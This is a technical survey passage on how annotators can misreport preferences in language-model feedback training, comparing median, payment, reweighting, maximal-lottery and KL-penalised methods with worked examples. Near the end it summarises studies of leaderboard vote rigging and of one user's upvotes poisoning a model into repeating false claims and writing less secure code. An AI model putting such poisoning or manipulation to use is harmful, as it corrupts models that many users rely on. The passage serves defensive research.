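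A similar bound applies to lost welfare. One term, of order √(d/k), comes from using medians instead of averages, and another, of order k√(d/n), comes from estimation error. If the number of annotators doubles, each must provide four times as many labels to keep the estimation term constant. The bound holds whether annotators are honest or follow any strategy that is at least as good for them as every alternative, whatever the other annotators do. Such a strategy may exaggerate a weight but never reverses its sign.

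### A majority vote on each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that their method converges to the best policy as the numbers of annotators and labels increase. Their proof relies on the median of many independently drawn weights approaching the average, which is true for symmetric distributions but not in general. Suppose 60% of annotators give a feature a weight of −1, 40% give it a weight of 3, and the developer can set the feature anywhere between −1 and 1. The average weight is 0.6, so welfare is highest at 1. But the median is −1, so the method sets the feature to −1, where welfare is lowest, however many annotators take part.

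With exact weights, only the sign of the median matters, and that sign depends on what most annotators want. The method therefore amounts to a majority vote on each feature, even though its stated aim is to maximise a welfare measure that counts strength of preference.

Voting on each feature separately can also produce a result that everyone dislikes. Consider three annotators and three features, each of which the developer can set between −1 and 1:

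| Annotator | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Weight on feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 1 |

Two of the three annotators like each feature, so the method sets all three features to 1, and each annotator gets a reward of −1. If the developer set all three to −1 instead, each annotator would get a reward of 1. A maximal lottery over responses that included both options would never return the first, because all three annotators prefer the second.

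The guarantee covers only annotators who act alone, so coalitions can still gain by misreporting. In the same example, if annotators 1 and 2 both pretend to dislike every feature, all three medians become negative and everyone's reward rises from −1 to 1.

### When features depend on one another

The guarantee also requires the achievable combinations of features to fill a hyperrectangle, a box with one dimension for each feature. For a single prompt, the developer can reach every weighted average of the available responses' features. These averages fill a box with d dimensions only if there is a response at each of its 2^d corners. With ten features, this means 1,024 responses, including one that scores highest on every feature.

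The examples behind the lower bound don't meet this condition. In those examples, each response has its own feature, so making one response more likely makes others less likely. The median method's guarantee therefore doesn't contradict the lower bound, but it doesn't apply to the kind of problem the lower bound covers.

Averaging over many prompts helps only in special cases. Wojtowicz and colleagues study models that choose between two responses to each prompt. They show that the achievable effects form a zonotope, a shape made by adding line segments, with one segment for the difference between each prompt's two responses. It follows that this shape is a box aligned with the feature axes only if each prompt's two responses differ in a single feature. Real responses rarely differ in only one feature, since a more detailed answer, for example, is usually also longer.

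If the condition fails, annotators can gain by lying even under the exact median. Suppose response a scores 1/2 on detail and 1/2 on brevity, and b scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on brevity. Three annotators give these features the weights (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 0). The median weights are 1 and 1, so a wins by 1 to 3/4. The first annotator prefers b, because it is worth 2.25 to her and a is worth 2. If she reports a weight of 0 on brevity, the median for brevity falls to 0 and b wins. She likes brevity, but she understates this because she can get more of it only by giving up detail.

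Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the box condition by holding a separate vote on each choice between two responses. An annotator's vote then affects only that choice, so she should always vote for the response she prefers. This holds for majority voting and for maximal lotteries, which return the majority's choice when there are only two responses. Majority rule becomes open to manipulation once a prompt has three or more responses, as language model prompts do.

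The same paper identifies conditions under which ordinary RLHF is strategyproof. Annotators must label without noise, training and deployment must use the same distribution of pairs, and the model must choose between responses with the probabilities implied by the fitted rewards, instead of always returning the better one. Probabilistic choice removes the incentive to lie, as it does when selection is proportional to the Borda count. If honest labels are noisy, as Kleine Buening and colleagues assume, an annotator still gains by labelling more consistently than she would if she were honest.

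### Payments

Another approach is to charge people for their influence. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider groups, such as hospitals or company departments, that share a model. Each group reports a whole reward model and its number of members. The developer maximises total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model. Without payments, a group can usually gain by lying, for instance by understating the value of the response it likes least.

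The proposed charge is a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, under which each group pays for the loss it causes the others. Suppose group A values only response a, at 5, while groups B and C value only response b, at 3 and 1. If we ignore the penalty, the developer returns a, because its total value is 5 and b's is 4. A pays 4, which is what B and C lose, and is left with 1. If B claims to value b at 5, the developer returns b, and B pays 4 because A loses 5 and C gains 1. B values b at only 3, so lying leaves it 1 worse off than telling the truth.

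A group's reward minus its payment equals everyone's total reward minus the penalty, less an amount that doesn't depend on the group's report. The developer already maximises total reward minus the penalty, so the group does best by reporting honestly. If each response's estimated reward is off by at most ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by lying about its rewards. Sun and colleagues tested the payment with two groups and versions of Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters. None of the lies they tried gave a group a better result than an honest report.

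The exact payments require an extra training run for each group, to find out what the developer would have done without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest approximations that need less computation. Reusing intermediate versions of the model avoids extra training but loses the exact guarantee. Stopping the extra runs early keeps the guarantee but may require the developer to pay some groups.

Developers normally pay annotators, so a developer could subtract the charge from a fixed wage, since a fixed amount doesn't affect the incentive to be honest. The harder problems are that the guarantee assumes people can express their preferences in money and that it doesn't stop coalitions. In the example, if B and C both claim to value b at 100, the developer returns b. Neither pays anything, because the other's report is enough to produce that result.

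### Reweighting annotators over time

In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) reward accurate annotators with influence instead of money. In each round, each annotator reports the probability that one response is better than another. The developer combines the reports in a weighted average, trains the model, and observes which responses customers prefer. The developer then reduces each annotator's weight in proportion to her average squared error.

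Squared error rewards honest forecasts. If an annotator thinks customers will prefer a response with probability 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected error of 0.21, while reporting 1 gives 0.30. Over T rounds, the total error of the combined forecasts exceeds that of the best single annotator by at most the order of √T. With a simple average, the excess can grow in proportion to T. Hao and Duan tested this only with simulated annotators.

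The proof assumes that annotators want as much total weight as possible and that they expect customers to share their preferences. An annotator who wants to change the model has different incentives. In the last round, for example, she has no future weight to protect, so she can exaggerate freely. If she knows that customers disagree with her, she can keep her weight only by reporting their preferences instead of her own.

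Hao and Duan also find that the median is not truthful in their setting, because annotators who want influence try to guess where the median will be. Kleine Buening and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because their annotators care about the final policy. The median can therefore encourage or discourage honesty, depending on what annotators want.

| Method | What annotators are assumed to want | A motive it does not cover |
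|---|---|---|
| Median of weights (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | a policy with high expected reward for themselves | helping a coalition |
| Payments (Sun and colleagues) | high expected reward minus payment | influence that they value above any charge |
| Reweighting (Hao and Duan) | as much weight as possible | changing the model's behaviour |

All three assume that annotators make an effort. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose a model in which annotators choose both how hard to work and whether to be honest, since careless labels can do as much damage as false ones.

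### Strength of preference against majorities

Those who favour maximal lotteries and those who want truthfulness built in disagree partly about what the developer should maximise. Suppose 51 annotators value x 0.01 more than y, while 49 value y one point more than x. Total reward is much higher for y, but a maximal lottery always chooses x. To account for the minority's stronger preference, the developer has to measure preference strength, which gives annotators a reason to overstate it. The median method removes most of this incentive by ignoring strength almost entirely, so it would also choose x in this example.

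Majority rule can also achieve high welfare. When all annotators share a second choice worth almost as much as their different favourites, a maximal lottery selects it and achieves nearly all the possible welfare. The lower bound doesn't apply to maximal lotteries because they aren't strategyproof.

The two sides also ask for different guarantees. The theorems about maximal lotteries rule out any gain from certain kinds of lies but don't limit how much an annotator can gain from other lies, while an ε-strategyproof method keeps the gain from any lie small, though not necessarily zero.

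With four or more responses, no Condorcet-consistent rule can provide this guarantee for arbitrarily small ε. The earlier proof with five annotators still works if we allow small gains, but its comparisons now imply that the lotteries for the two profiles are close to the original ones, rather than equal to them. Annotator 2 can still move almost a third of the probability from her worst response to her second-best. As before, the argument extends to larger odd numbers of annotators, so the possible gain does not shrink as the population grows. A developer who wants a small ε for every profile must therefore sometimes pass over a Condorcet winner or restrict which preferences and responses can occur.

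## What changes when the votes are training data

Most of the theorems assume that annotators rank every response to one prompt and that the developer computes the lottery exactly. In training, each annotator labels a few pairs, a preference model predicts the rest, and a penalty keeps the result close to a reference model. Sparse labels and generalisation weaken the guarantees, but the penalty adds a protection that an exact maximal lottery lacks.

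### Labels on a few pairs

Halpern and colleagues point out that annotators label only a small fraction of the possible comparisons. The participation theorem still applies if an unlabelled pair counts as zero and the margins are sums of votes. But the theorem then applies only to an annotator's gain on the pairs she labelled, although she may care about the others.

Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and the developer asks an annotator only about a and b. As long as her label doesn't overturn a majority, it changes the probability of c but not the ratio between the probabilities of a and b. Under the theorem, she therefore counts as indifferent to her own label. Under expected utility, she should mark a as better if she values c more than the current lottery, and b if she values c less. If c is her least favourite, she should mark b even if she prefers a.

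An annotator who labels all three pairs could also submit a cycle, but this doesn't help a liar as long as no majority changes direction. She wants to widen the majority that sets her favourite's weight and narrow the one that sets her least favourite's weight. Cyclic labels can't do both, because they widen all three majorities or narrow all three, so her best set of labels always fits some ranking. A developer who discards cyclic labels may therefore remove some careless annotators, but won't remove those who lie in this way.

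### Sums and averages

Maura-Rivero and colleagues define the margin as a difference between two numbers of annotators. Khalaf and colleagues divide this difference by the number of labels on the pair, and set the margin to zero if the pair has no labels. A preference model also estimates shares rather than counts. The two definitions give the same lottery when everyone labels every pair, but not when some pairs have more labels than others.

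Suppose five annotators have compared a with b, and a leads 3 to 2. Fifty have compared b with c, and b leads 30 to 20. Fifty have compared c with a, and c leads 30 to 20. Another annotator, who ranks a first, b second and c third, then honestly labels a over b and b over c.

| Margins | Her labels | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | without | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Averages | with | 28.8% | 26.7% | 44.5% |
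| Sums | without | 47.6% | 47.6% | 4.8% |
| Sums | with | 47.8% | 43.5% | 8.7% |

With averages, her label on a and b raises that majority from 60% to 67%, because few people have labelled the pair. Her label on b and c raises the other majority only from 60% to 61%. The first label helps c, her least favourite, far more than the second helps a. Taking part honestly therefore leaves her worse off under every utility function. This can't happen with summed margins and full rankings.

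With sums, her PC gain on the two pairs she labelled is exactly zero, as the theory predicts. She still loses on the pair she wasn't asked to label, because c becomes almost twice as likely.

Sums have a different drawback, because they make the lottery depend on how many labels each pair receives. In the example, every majority is 60%, and the lottery rarely returns c only because the developer collected few labels comparing a with b. Collecting equally many labels on every pair would remove the conflict between the two definitions, but a developer can't do this for everything a model might write.

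Averaging also gives a lot of influence to the first annotator to label a pair. Her single label creates a margin of 1, the same as if a thousand annotators had labeled it unanimously.

### One label, many comparisons

A preference model learns from all the pairs together. Halpern and colleagues describe three ways it has to generalise: to new responses, to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a wider population. An annotator's label on one prompt can therefore influence answers to prompts she never saw, which may give her a reason to lie even when each prompt has only two responses.

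Suppose a preference model can't distinguish questions about doses from questions about symptoms, so it pools their labels. For each question, the trained model can answer directly or refer the user to a doctor. One annotator wants direct answers about doses, worth 1 to her, and referrals for symptoms, worth 0.4. Without her labels, referral leads by one vote.

If she honestly labels one question of each kind, her labels cancel out. The model refers users to a doctor in both cases, and she gets 0.4. If she marks the direct answer as better both times, it wins by one vote and she gets 1. With a separate vote on each kind of question, she would have no reason to lie.

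Pooling also weakens the guarantee for absolute winners. Even if a majority of annotators want direct answers about doses, the labels on symptoms can outweigh their preference. Real preference models separate prompts far better than this one, but the theorems don't show how much separation is enough to restore the guarantee.

### How the penalty limits a lie

Developers usually measure a policy's distance from the reference model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a response. The penalised game subtracts τ times this divergence from each policy's payoff. Halpern and colleagues note that this game has a unique equilibrium, so the developer needs no rule for breaking ties.

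The equilibrium π satisfies

π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y,π)/τ),

where μ is the reference model and P(y,π) is the probability that a random annotator prefers y to a response drawn from π. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that the equilibrium moves by at most a constant times the largest change in the payoffs, but the constant grows steeply with the size of the payoffs. A simpler bound follows from the symmetry of the game.

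Let π be the equilibrium with honest labels and π′ the equilibrium after a lie. Let δ be the largest change in any preference probability, and D the total probability that moves between responses.

1. Take logarithms of the two equilibrium conditions and subtract one from the other. Multiply the result for each response y by π(y) − π′(y), and add up over all responses. The left side is the KL divergence of π from π′ plus that of π′ from π. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, this is at least 4D².
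2. Every policy beats itself exactly half the time, so most terms on the right side cancel. What remains is 1/τ times the change in the probability that π beats π′.
3. The lie can't change how often π beats itself. The remaining change therefore comes only from the part where π and π′ differ, and it is at most 2δD.

Together, these steps give 4D² ≤ 2δD/τ, and hence

D ≤ δ/(2τ).

If n annotators label every pair, k liars can change each preference probability by at most k/n, so they can move at most k/(2nτ) of the probability assigned to responses. If an annotator values her best response at 1 and her worst at 0, this is also the most she can gain in expected utility. In the example with four responses and 103 annotators, a single lie moved 64% of the probability under the exact maximal lottery. With τ = 0.05, it could move at most 10%.

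The policy therefore changes continuously with the margins, without jumps at ties. The bound applies to coalitions and to every utility function. It implies that penalised Nash learning is ε-strategyproof, which no Condorcet-consistent rule can be for small ε when there are four or more responses. That impossibility does not apply to the penalised rule because it no longer always returns the Condorcet winner.

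The following table shows the cost for two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, when 60% of 1,000 annotators prefer the first.

| τ | Probability of the majority's choice | Most that one liar can move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62% | 0.25% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 1% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 5% |

Sparse labels make the bound much weaker. If only five people have labelled a pair, reversing one label changes the preference probability by 1/5, and at τ = 0.05 the bound then rules nothing out. The bound depends on how far one annotator can move the preference model's predictions, not on how many annotators there are.

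The penalty has a similar effect on reward modelling. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that changing one label changes the probability of any response by at most a factor of e^ε. The result holds when rewards are weighted sums of d known features and the n comparisons cover all features well. In that case, ε is proportional to d/(nη), where η is the strength of the penalty.

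Zhang and colleagues studied privacy, but the same inequality limits how much an annotator can gain by lying. With 100 features, 100,000 comparisons and η = 0.1, their formula can give an ε of about 0.17, so changing one label changes a response's probability by at most 18%. This guarantee covers only one label. For an annotator who supplies a hundred, ε is about 17, so the bound is useless.

The participation theorem still holds with the penalty if the developer uses summed margins and keeps the size of the penalty fixed as annotators join. The penalty then acts like an extra participant with fixed preferences, and its contributions cancel in the proof. If the developer uses averages and everyone labels every pair, an annotator may lose by taking part. By PC, her loss is at most 2τ times the amount by which her participation reduces the policy's KL divergence from the reference.

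### Who would lie, and what she would need to know

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. But in a three-response cycle, an annotator who lies strategically also has to know which way the cycle runs. She can estimate the lottery by sampling the deployed model many times, and from that work out the relative sizes of the margins. Under an exact maximal lottery, she can't work out the direction this way, because reversing all three majorities leaves the lottery the same.

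An annotator also needs a reason to misreport. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't consider misreporting a major issue for current chatbots, but expect it to matter more as algorithms make more consequential decisions. Incentives probably differ a lot between kinds of annotator, although no study seems to have compared them.

Paid raters usually see only the pairs a developer assigns them, and their wage doesn't depend on how the model turns out, so they have more reason to be careless than strategic. If the developer pays them for agreeing with other raters, they have a reason to guess the majority's view instead of giving their own. If they all guessed correctly, every margin would be the same size, and the maximal lottery would be the same as Hoang's variant.

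Volunteers are more likely to care about the result, since that may be why they take part. On public platforms, they can also choose their prompts and see the current standings.

Organised users can share what they know, agree on what to mark and cast many votes. A company that wants its model to rank highly has a motive to organise this. *The Battling Influencers Game* (2025) models competition between people who supply alignment data and finds that exaggeration is rational. An annotator can't exaggerate a label on a single pair, but can get a similar effect by supplying more labels than others.

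### What researchers have observed

The best evidence on coordinated votes comes from offline simulations of attacks on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The simulations show what coordinated voters could do, but not how often people vote this way.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that roughly a thousand votes could promote a chosen model or demote a competitor if the platform had no defences. It also describes work with the platform's developers on protections such as login requirements and limits on voting speed, which by its analysis make an attack much more expensive. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and found that hundreds of new votes were enough to improve a model's rank. The most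 efficient strategies also used contests in which the target model didn't take part.

A ranking can be fragile even without an attacker. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) removed two votes, 0.003% of the data, and a different version of GPT-4 took first place. In both of the removed votes, the new leader had lost to a much weaker model.

These studies concern Bradley–Terry scores, which combine results against all opponents. The two votes in the last study would not change a maximal lottery, provided that the leading models still beat the weaker ones. The lottery would depend instead on the direct contest between the two leaders, and could change abruptly if that contest were close.

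Votes can also change a model itself. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports that one ordinary user, with only prompts and upvotes or downvotes, could make a model trained on that feedback repeat false claims or write less secure code for all users. This is direct evidence that a few labels can affect far more than the responses they rate.

Most of these attacks don't fit the definition of strategic misreporting. The attackers cast extra votes, whereas in the theory each annotator submits one set of labels, so strategyproofness doesn't protect against them. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, treats tactical voting as only one of many kinds of manipulation. Another is changing who counts as a member of society.

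It also doesn't help when an annotator honestly wants something harmful. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a real user who responded positively after getting a model to break its safety rules. This user may have been sincere. A developer needs other safeguards here, such as a majority of annotators who reject such answers.

Carelessness is less damaging to a maximal lottery. If a fixed share of labels on every pair is random, all average margins shrink by the same factor, and the exact lottery computed from them doesn't change. If training penalizes distance from the reference model, the smaller margins leave the trained model closer to the reference. Carelessness does more harm if it is concentrated on certain pairs, such as those with long responses.

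Some researchers make no assumption about annotators' motives and ask how much damage arbitrary false labels can do. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) studies how to approximate a Nash equilibrium when an adversary has corrupted a fraction of the preference data. Its games have several agents acting over time, so the results don't directly apply to Nash learning for language models. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a Nash-trained model resists strategic misreporting by annotators, so the arguments on both sides are still theoretical.

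### Robust lotteries

Maximal lotteries can also change sharply when the mix of annotators or prompts shifts, even if every annotator reports honestly. Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries to reduce this sensitivity. Their method divides annotators into groups, each with its own margins, and allows a share ρ of the total weight to move between groups. The robust lottery maximises its worst-case margin across all opponents and permitted weights. With ρ = 0 it is the ordinary maximal lottery, and with ρ = 1 it maximises its worst-case margin in the least favourable group.

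In an experiment on votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), users were grouped by the language of their prompts. For some pairs of models, two randomly chosen groups disagreed about which was better more than 40% of the time. The maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a robust lottery divided it among four models. As ρ increased, the lowest win rate in any group rose on votes held back for testing, while win rates fell modestly in the groups that had done best. The gap between win rates on the original votes and on the held-back votes fell from about 6% to 2%.

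A robust lottery protects against a group that changes its weight by turning out in large numbers, as long as the change stays within ρ. It doesn't protect against false labels, and it creates a new way to gain influence. Suppose groups are defined by language and 99% of annotators prefer a to b. If the other 1% are spread evenly across languages, a wins in every group, and the lottery always returns a. If they all write in a language nobody else uses, they form their own group, and with ρ = 1 the lottery returns b half the time. For any ρ below 0.49, the lottery still always returns a. A developer using robust lotteries should therefore keep ρ moderate or define groups by something annotators can't easily change.

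*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead limits each group's influence directly. Whatever a group reports, the probability of its response can be at most γ₁w + γ₂, where w is the group's share of the population, γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. With γ₁ = 1, the response of a group that makes up 10% of the population has at most a 10% chance of being chosen, as under random dictatorship. But the limit is below 1 for every group smaller than the whole population, so even a response that 60% of annotators rank first could never be certain to be chosen. A rule that meets this limit would have to give up the protection for absolute winners, the strongest guarantee that maximal lotteries offer.
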